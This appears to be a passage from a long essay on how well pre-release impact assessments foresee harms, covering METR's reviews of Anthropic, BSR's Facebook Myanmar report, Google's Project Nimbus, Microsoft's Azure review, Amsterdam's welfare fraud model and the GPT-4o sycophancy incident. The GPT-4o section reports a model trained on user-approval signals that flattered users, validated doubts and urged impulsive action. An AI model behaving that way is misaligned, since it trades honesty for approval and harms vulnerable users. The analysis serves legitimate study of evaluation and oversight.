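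The reviews show that outsiders with access to a company will sometimes contradict it in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote publicly that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and expected the company to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These disagreements are encouraging evidence of candour, but they cannot establish how accurate METR's judgments are.

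### Honest assessors can still be wrong

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution that was already coming out of a pipe or chimney, and an honest auditor could measure it accurately with established laboratory methods. Someone who assesses an AI model before release has to predict what it will do and how people will use it. Independence can remove a reason to hide predicted harms, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate.

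AI assessors do not yet have measurements as reliable as those of a pollution laboratory. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of how humans might lose control of AI is at an early stage. Developers report scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only taught it to pass the tests. Cotra, who works at METR, supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that people are discussing auditing without having agreed on what to measure.

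METR's staff have misjudged the pace of change without any obvious financial reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The forecast and the estimate may not measure quite the same thing. Still, METR seems to have changed its view because it had access to the data, and its independence alone had not led it to do so.

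The repeat measurements in Gujarat would also be hard to copy for forecasts. A college could test the same chimney ten days later, and an inaccurate auditor would earn less. Two teams could assess the same AI model separately, and a large disagreement would show that at least one was wrong. But if they agreed, they might both have overlooked the same use. Nobody could check that until people had used the model for some time, and by then the developer might have changed it.

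## Facebook in Myanmar and Google's cloud contract with Israel

Even an impartial assessor has to work out which of a product's many uses will do harm. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) faced this problem with two different products. In 2018 it assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar, after mass violence against the country's Rohingya minority. In early 2021, according to leaked documents, it advised Google on a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, before Google signed it. Social networks and cloud services resemble general-purpose AI in that their users decide what to do with them.

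### Six years of warnings

In 2009, fewer than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet. By 2018, about 20 million used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet at all. Most phones came with the app already installed, and shop owners often set up the accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Civil society groups are already raising concerns with Facebook |
| August 2017 | The army begins an operation that drives more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh |
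| May 2018 | BSR starts its assessment |
| July 2018 | Facebook widens its policy on removing misinformation that could contribute to violence |
| August 2018 | UN investigators call for prosecutions; Facebook bans the army's commander-in-chief |
| September 2018 | BSR finishes its work |
| 5 November 2018 | Facebook publishes the report |

The assessment therefore came about six years after the early warnings and a year after the worst violence. Douek (2018) points out in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar* that a company should ideally carry out such a study when it enters a country, and that people had foreseen Facebook's part in the violence many years earlier.

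Facebook had no obvious moment of entry into Myanmar. It had no office, staff or data centre there, and people started using it through phone shops. A mining company, by contrast, has to apply for a permit, which gives somebody a reason to ask for a study. This difference may help explain why Facebook did not commission an assessment at the start, but not why it delayed in the following years, when people in Myanmar kept telling the company what was happening. One of them told BSR that Facebook took real action only after four years of appeals, when a letter from civil society groups attracted attention.

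### What BSR examined

BSR's team visited Myanmar twice for *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). They consulted about 60 people, interviewed Facebook employees and read company documents. During one visit, they took part in meetings that Facebook had organised. Facebook paid for the work and could comment before BSR completed the final version, but BSR kept editorial control.

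The consultants started from the rights in the main international treaties. They ranked the possible harms by severity, then judged how likely each was over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much influence the company had. Threats to life and safety came first. BSR considered it highly likely that people would keep using Facebook to spread hate speech and incite violence, since they were already doing so.

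The most contested part of BSR's report is its conclusion that Facebook was directly linked to the violence but neither caused nor contributed to it, because users had written the posts and broken Facebook's rules. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should help remedy harm it caused or contributed to, but need not provide a remedy itself if the harm is only linked to its products or business relationships.

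Douek objects that this ignores the News Feed algorithm, which decides which posts people see. If the algorithm shows an inflammatory post to a million people who would not otherwise have seen it, Facebook has done more than host the post. BSR itself accepted that Facebook contributes to a violation of free speech when it removes a legitimate post by mistake. If Facebook is responsible for what it takes down, it is presumably also responsible for what it promotes.

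*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that BSR dealt with the atrocities only cursorily. The Guiding Principles require companies to "identify and assess" their impacts, but BSR's stated objective was to "identify and prioritize" them. The commentary also wrongly claims that BSR did not consider whether Facebook was directly linked to the harm; BSR said repeatedly that it was. The main criticism is fair, however, since BSR itself describes its priorities and recommendations as focused on the future.

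BSR defends this choice in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a post it published with the report. UN investigators, journalists and campaigners had already documented the past, and BSR did not want to repeat their work. Unlike those investigators, however, BSR could interview Facebook's employees. It might have established who at the company received the warnings from 2012 onwards, what those people thought of them and who decided against hiring more Burmese speakers. The Australian parliament answered similar questions about Juukan Gorge, and its answers were more useful than the general finding that Rio Tinto should have done better.

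Facebook was blunter about its past than its consultants, BSR, were. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, wrote for the company that BSR had concluded Facebook wasn't "doing enough" before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and that Facebook agreed. BSR had attributed the view that earlier efforts fell short to its interviewees and to Facebook. The admission did not impress Michael Lwin, the co-founder of a social enterprise in Yangon, whom BSR had consulted. Devex quotes him as describing the company's usual response to trouble as "damage control".

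### Which recommendations Facebook carried out

Douek counts 29 recommendations in the report. The public record on some of the main ones is as follows.

| Recommendation | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Keep building a team that knows Myanmar | Had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers by November 2018 |
| Apply a stricter policy to dangerous misinformation | Widened the policy in July 2018, before BSR finished |
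| Help Myanmar adopt Unicode, the standard text encoding | Stopped offering the local alternative to new users |
| Assess other high-risk countries | Published summaries for Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka in May 2020 |
| Give evidence to international investigators | Had begun giving preserved data to a UN body by August 2020 |
| Adopt a human rights policy | Adopted one in March 2021 |
| Publish a regular enforcement report for Myanmar | Released some figures in 2018 without committing to a regular report |

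Facebook acted on much of what BSR proposed, but the assessment probably prompted only some of it. By mid-2018 the company was under pressure from the press and the UN, and by August it had set its target of 100 reviewers. It would very likely have hired them without BSR's advice. BSR also noted that assessments in several other countries had already begun. Its *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) introduces the summary for Cambodia, which may have resulted as much from that earlier programme as from the report on Myanmar.

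It is harder to tell whether the measures reduced harm. Warofka reports that Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. It had found 63 per cent of them before any user reported them, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017. That is a large improvement in detection, but the figures cover only the posts Facebook acted on, so they do not show how much hate speech remained.

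Hate speech is still a problem on Facebook in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) records 612 posts serious enough to call for action, found during a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Of these, 232 were on Facebook. The total includes only the posts that one organisation found, so it is a minimum and cannot be compared with Facebook's own count from 2018.

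BSR listed a government block on Facebook among the risks in Myanmar for the next five years. It ranked the likelihood fairly low, below that of mistaken removals of posts, because the government itself relied on the platform, but warned that the government might retaliate if Facebook acted against the army's interests. In February 2021 the army seized power and, within days, ordered the country's networks to block Facebook. BSR had identified the harm and who would likely cause it, but it gave no probability, so the forecast can't be scored. Some of its other statements about the future could not have been wrong, such as the remark that the army might give up power or seek more of it.

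### The advice Google received before signing

Project Nimbus is a contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including the military. Google announced its part in May 2021. Most of what the public knows about Google's assessment of the deal comes from leaked internal documents described in two articles, The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (December 2024) and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Readers have to rely on the reporters' selection from the documents. Neither article reports that Google denied they were genuine.

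Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants wrote the main document a few months before the company won the contract. They warned that customers could use Google's services to facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank". They also worried about Google's reputation. The Intercept reports that they expected the company to have "very limited visibility" into how the government used the software and no right to restrict which services and information the government moved to the cloud.

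According to The New York Times, BSR recommended that Google withhold AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, carry out due diligence to check that customers used the services as intended, and write its AI principles into the contract. At that time, those principles ruled out using Google's AI for weapons, surveillance or human rights violations.

Google seems to have followed little of this advice. It had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries but not in Israel, and the contract did not include its AI principles. Google obtained a right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy, which forbids them to violate other people's legal rights. But in a later internal document, Google's staff expected the government to comply with this policy because the government "should not be posting harmful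 content itself". They seem to have been thinking of harms such as computer viruses and sexual images rather than what an army might do with a tool that detects objects in video.

It is also unclear how far Google could use its right to suspend service. Shortly after the award, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow Google to end its service to the government. This may be compatible with a right to suspend if Google can suspend a particular customer but cannot withdraw entirely. The Intercept reports that Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years, and that the government's requirements override Google's terms where the two conflict. An assessment before signing matters more than usual in such a deal, because the company will have fewer chances to act on what it learns later.

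Israel has understandable reasons for these conditions. Local governments and health care providers also use Nimbus, and few governments would want a foreign company to be able to switch off a hospital's computers because of a protest or a foreign court order. A finance ministry spokesperson told The New York Times that Nimbus would improve Israelis' daily lives and help new technology companies, but declined to comment on how the military used it.

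Google has long defended Nimbus, The Intercept reports, by saying that the contract is not meant for classified or very sensitive work, or for military work connected with weapons or intelligence. Google forecast $525 million in revenue from the defence ministry over the life of the deal, compared with $208 million from the rest of central government. This does not necessarily contradict its statement, because a defence ministry also does routine work such as running payrolls and warehouses. According to the leaked documents, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the ministry and the domestic security agency, while a separate contract covers classified work. Google's statement may therefore be accurate but omit much that would worry a human rights consultant.

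Critics see the documents as evidence that Google knowingly failed to act. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of them for The Intercept, said that accepting such limited oversight contradicts the idea of due diligence. *Google and Amazon*, a commentary on the two companies, calls waiting for definitive proof "willful blindness." In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised its shareholders to vote against an independent audit of how it checks such uses, saying its existing oversight was sufficient. That February, Google had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. If the contract had included those principles, the bans might still have applied to Israel after Google dropped them.

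The two articles do not identify a specific violation committed with Nimbus, though they name some customers whose work is controversial, including a state-owned arms manufacturer and an agency that distributes land in the West Bank. The lack of a documented case might mean that the warning was a false alarm, or that nobody outside the Israeli government, including Google, was in a position to find one. The advisers had predicted that the company would not be able to tell, and they appear to have been right about that.

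### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. In early 2025 employees and journalists raised concerns that the military was using these services to harm people in Gaza. To investigate, Microsoft and an outside firm it hired interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May Microsoft (2025) reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to target or harm people in the conflict, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

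Microsoft acknowledged that this finding was limited because the company could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Fortune noted at the time that Microsoft would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, the unit was the intelligence agency Unit 8200, and the system recorded millions of mobile phone calls a day. Leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, with a smaller part in Ireland, though it is unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Microsoft says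 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Seven weeks after the article, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had switched off certain storage and AI services. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access" because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

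His explanation is only partly convincing. The second review did not open the customer's files either. It relied on Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, which included evidence of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The first review had also looked at documents, and most of the relevant records must already have existed. The difference was that the second review had a precise allegation to check. When a service has a vast number of uses, reviewers who ask only whether anyone is misusing it can easily answer "no evidence". They learn much more by asking why a particular unit needs so much storage in a particular country.

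The first review may also have found nothing because some staff knew more than they thought they could share with head office. Microsoft has not said so, but in 2026 it promised to re-examine how it manages employees with security clearances in some countries and to give them clearer guidance, which suggests that this may have happened.

### Developments in 2026

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) in Britain, reports that Alon Haimovich, Microsoft's general manager in Israel, left along with senior staff in the subsidiary's governance department, and that Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French management. The institute emphasises that outside journalism, not criticism from employees, triggered the company's action.

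In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. On 4 June the company announced the end of its inquiry, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. But Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* contains only a few paragraphs on the findings, which had not changed since September. The company did not publish Covington's report, and most assessments in the industry are also kept private.

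The summary lists five areas for improvement. Microsoft will strengthen its reviews of national security contracts before signing, re-examine how it handles security clearances, and review its policies when circumstances change. It will also train employees to recognise problems and has given them a way to report concerns anonymously. These changes don't let the company look at customers' content, but they should help close what was probably the more serious gap, which was that head office didn't know what its own sales staff and engineers knew.

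Microsoft ended its part in the storage by withdrawing the services, but this may not have helped the people whose calls the unit had recorded. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and it still supplies other services, including protection against cyberattacks.

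The withdrawal may also have had drawbacks. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an October 2026 article on a community news site, reports that the restrictions are complicating an American prosecution. The defendant, from Gaza, is accused of taking part in the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. If the report is right, material from the same customer's systems can be used in an ordinary criminal trial, which few people would call an abuse.

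### What a seller can see, and what it chooses not to

Facebook may have failed to foresee how people would use its product when Myanmar first came online, but for years afterwards it had warnings and acted on them too slowly. Google's advisers foresaw the danger, and the company signed the contract anyway. Microsoft had foreseen this type of abuse and prohibited it in its standard terms, but did not notice what appears to have been a large breach. A better forecast would have made little difference to Google or Microsoft. Google needed someone with the authority to refuse the contract or insist on different terms, and Microsoft needed a way to check whether a customer was following those it had set.

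The companies also differed in why they could see only part of what their customers did. Facebook stored the posts on its own servers and could have read them, but had too few employees who understood Burmese. Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' files, and had good reason to, because hospitals, law firms and human rights groups rely on the same promise. Google accepted limits that the buyer had written into the tender. Sellers are completely unable to see how their software is used only when customers run it on their own machines, and even then the seller chose to supply it in that form.

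Without reading any content, a seller knows who the customer is, which services they buy, how much they use and what its own engineers have helped to build. At an ordinary audio quality of 128 kilobits per second, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of recordings. That volume would justify asking the customer what the storage is for and treating a refusal to answer as a reason for concern, though it proves nothing alone, because an army might also store satellite images or drone video.

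The developers of general-purpose AI models face similar choices. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could watch for abuse, but it may promise business customers not to keep or read their data. Developers usually make such decisions before release, so an assessor can examine them even when the eventual uses are unknown. She can ask what the developer will be able to see for each type of customer, who will check, and whether the developer can stop the service if it finds a problem. If the answers are poor, she has to judge the sale by the worst plausible use, as BSR apparently did when it advised Google to withhold its AI tools from the Israeli military.

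## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam could see far more of what happened to its software than Google or Microsoft could, because it built a model for one purpose, used it only in its own offices and could check the results. The model, Smart Check, labelled each new application for welfare benefits as worth investigating or not. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on 1,582 real applications in 2023 and then dropped it.

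Much of the public record comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, published in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and elsewhere. The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

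### Purpose and data

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay it. The city projected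 savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and staff could see how each fact affected the score. The developers left gender, nationality and age out of the final version and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postal codes.

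The training data had two weaknesses. Staff had labelled past cases as "investigation worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

### Reviews and objections

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, similar in aim to the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, notes that Deloitte had developed the risk model that the national benefits service used until 2020.

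The people the model would score were less convinced. In late 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to an account on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that variables such as year of birth would make the model discriminatory, that the city's use of personal data was out of proportion to the problem, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. The council pointed out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

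The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. But removing a variable could address only the first objection, since the second would have applied even to an unbiased model.

### The first test and the choice of a fairness measure

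In May 2022 the team tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged the model's fairness by the share of each group it wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

| Per 100 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
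| Flags | 53 | 35 |
| Wrong flags | 18 | 14 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |

The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by the city's measure, in the second row. The measure in the third row shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants instead, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose its measure because investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

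Making the model fairer by one measure could make it less fair by the other. Suppose the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 18 to 14 and kept the 35 correct ones. The groups would then be equal in the second row, but 29 per cent of flags against non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 40 per cent for Dutch applicants. The gap in the third row would nearly double. Lighthouse found that, in practice, this gap grew substantially when the city corrected the model.

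The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

### Correcting the model

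The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. The model did not use nationality, but it could use facts that correlate with nationality, and reweighting weakened the link between those facts and a high score.

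The correction worked on the old applications, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picked out applications better than staff did. Both claims are still in the entry, although its status is now "out of use".

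The team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked for this. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, warns that overall accuracy and measures of parity between groups do not reveal such harms, and advises practitioners to compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting. Amsterdam made that comparison only for some groups, which limited what it could find.

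### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot between April and August 2023. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. The model flagged 408 of the 1,582 applications, about one in four. Staff worked through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

| Test | More wrong flags by nationality | More wrong flags by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
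| First model, old applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, old applications | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reappeared in the opposite direction. Lighthouse also found that the model's main effect was to increase the number of investigations, which were barely more likely to uncover a problem than before. The model probably flagged too many people because the developers had trained it on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. This made the score at which it flagged someone too low for ordinary applicants, but the developers could have raised it.

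The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for the 2023 applicants, who may have differed from earlier ones. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so some of the measured bias could have been their own. The reversal could also have been due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 per cent gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. A gap at least that large would occur more than one time in ten even if the model treated men and women equally.

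The city's final evaluation was more favourable than Lighthouse's. According to openresearch.amsterdam, it found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but its analysis of bias was inconclusive. The design of the pilot may explain why the two evaluations differ. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no direct comparison. If Lighthouse is right, both evaluations compared the pilot with results from an earlier period. The city could have avoided this by randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned half of the plants to a new audit system.

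### The decision to stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. The city could not rule out discrimination "with certainty", and he later said he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. Some of the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024.

Çapkurt objects to the alderman's standard because nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty. She thinks the question should be how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. As vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project, she is not neutral, but she is right about this. The city's audit office had recently made a similar point about algorithms in general. In an October 2023 letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport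 Algoritmen*, the city's executive agreed to discuss with the council how far it could exclude bias, but not until the first half of 2024. It would have been better to settle this before the pilot. With a standard such as "less biased than our caseworkers", the team would also have seen that it needed caseworkers to compare the model with.

### Who foresaw the problems

Before the pilot, the team found a serious bias in its first model, discovered that its caseworkers were biased too, and corrected the model's nationality bias on old data. It also concluded that the model was fairer and more accurate than caseworkers. The pilot did not support the claim about fairness, and the claim about accuracy remains in dispute. The team could have predicted from the training data that the model would flag too many applicants, but it discovered that the bias had reversed only when the model scored new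 applicants.

The Participation Council foresaw that the model might discriminate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that this was "precisely one of the reasons" the group had opposed the pilot. The council was right, but it did not say which groups would suffer. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, gave officials a more specific warning before the pilot. He wrote that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving it in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women. The later finding about parents supports his reasoning, though he had not named parents. Nobody seems to have predicted that the bias would shift to Dutch nationals.

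The council's most useful contribution may have been its argument about proportionality, which anyone could have checked with simple arithmetic. If 3 per cent of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that is about 47 applications. Even if the model had caught them all, the other 361 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. Some of them had probably made honest mistakes worth correcting, so the figure does not settle whether the model was proportionate, but the city could have considered it before anyone wrote any code.

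### A success, or a project that should never have begun?

The project's defenders see it as an example of responsible procedure. The city looked for a harm, found it in a small trial and stopped before the model could affect many more people. De Koning valued the willingness to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks progress requires trial and error and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

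De Zwart, by contrast, says the city used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, it is wrong to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. He would rather the city used an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the many protocols obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

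Both sides are partly right because they are judging different things. The procedure worked well as a test of the model. It covered the harm, the assessors named it, and the city acted before the model went into general use. But a bias test cannot show whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all, and the city considered that question too late. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the system "still failed", which is true of the model but too harsh on the assessment.

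Dropping the model also left the old bias in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, notes that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates, and adds that her group had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city protected applicants from a flawed model, but it has not shown that they are now treated more fairly.

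### Why Amsterdam could get an answer

Smart Check only sorted applications into two groups, so the team could count its mistakes. No single definition of a mistake covers everything a chatbot does. A chatbot's developer can test each task separately, but will miss any task that nobody thought to include.

The model also assessed only one group of people, welfare applicants. Amsterdam knew who they were and could compare error rates by sex, nationality and parenthood. Chatbot developers often don't know these things about their users.

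The city could check the outcome within weeks or months, because an investigator either found a problem with an application or did not. A chatbot's developer seldom learns the outcome. Amsterdam's evidence was still imperfect, because staff had to use their judgment and rarely reviewed applications the model had passed.

Finally, the city had the authority to stop using the model and could do so easily, because its caseworkers could resume their old work. A chatbot's developer is more likely to share this advantage than Amsterdam's others, because it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It can also start with a small group of users, as Amsterdam did. But Amsterdam's pilot worked because the team already knew which errors to count, and a chatbot's developer will not learn from a small release which of many possible harms to measure.

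## GPT-4o, flattery and emotional reliance

Unlike Amsterdam's model, GPT-4o had no fixed task, and ChatGPT users could talk to it about anything. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and that August published its system card, a document reporting the model's risks and test results. In it, OpenAI discussed the possibility that users would come to depend on the model emotionally. Less than nine months later, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they blame on the model.

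### What OpenAI foresaw in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is mostly about the model's new ability to hold a spoken conversation. In a short section on emotional reliance, OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the model and feel less need for human contact, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It added that a model that can complete tasks and remember details about its user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

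OpenAI had little evidence for its warning. During early tests, it had noticed people using language that might indicate a bond with the model, but it gave only one example, "This is our last day together", and no count. These instances seemed benign to OpenAI, which called for research over longer periods, with more varied users and independent academics. The section does not mention flattery, delusions or suicide. The warning contained no quantity, time frame or probability, so an environmental auditor would have had nothing to test.

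No release condition depended on emotional reliance. OpenAI's rule at the time covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. If a model's risk was high in any of these, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. The GPT-4o system card discussed emotional reliance in a separate chapter on societal effects, which set no threshold. The two outside assessors, METR and Apollo Research, looked at autonomy and scheming. The text version of GPT-4o had also been public for about three months when the card appeared.

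OpenAI studied persuasion much more thoroughly than emotional reliance. Unlike reliance, persuasion counted towards the decision to release the model. OpenAI tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people and surveyed opinions again a week later. It could have studied reliance in a similar way by asking volunteers to use the model every day for a month and comparing their friendships and moods before and after.

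### The update of April 2025

OpenAI first explained the failed update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It gave far more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI found that the updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

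The problem arose in a late stage of training. In this stage, the model writes responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

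The model then went through the usual checks.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mainly for misuse by malicious users | No failure reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |
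| Test for sycophancy | None existed |

The staff testers were worried about the model's tone and style, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Other staff were researching emotional reliance, though this work was not yet part of the release process. A longer list of possible harms would probably not have changed much, because the company already knew about sycophancy but had no pass-or-fail test for it.

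OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI responded quickly compared with Facebook in Myanmar, and it could do so because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old version.

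### Why user approval was a poor release test

In the user trial, known as an A/B test, some people get the new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the groups on averages such as the share of thumbs-up ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These are reasonable ways to find out whether a model has become ruder or less useful, but they do not work for flattery, because many people like being agreed with.

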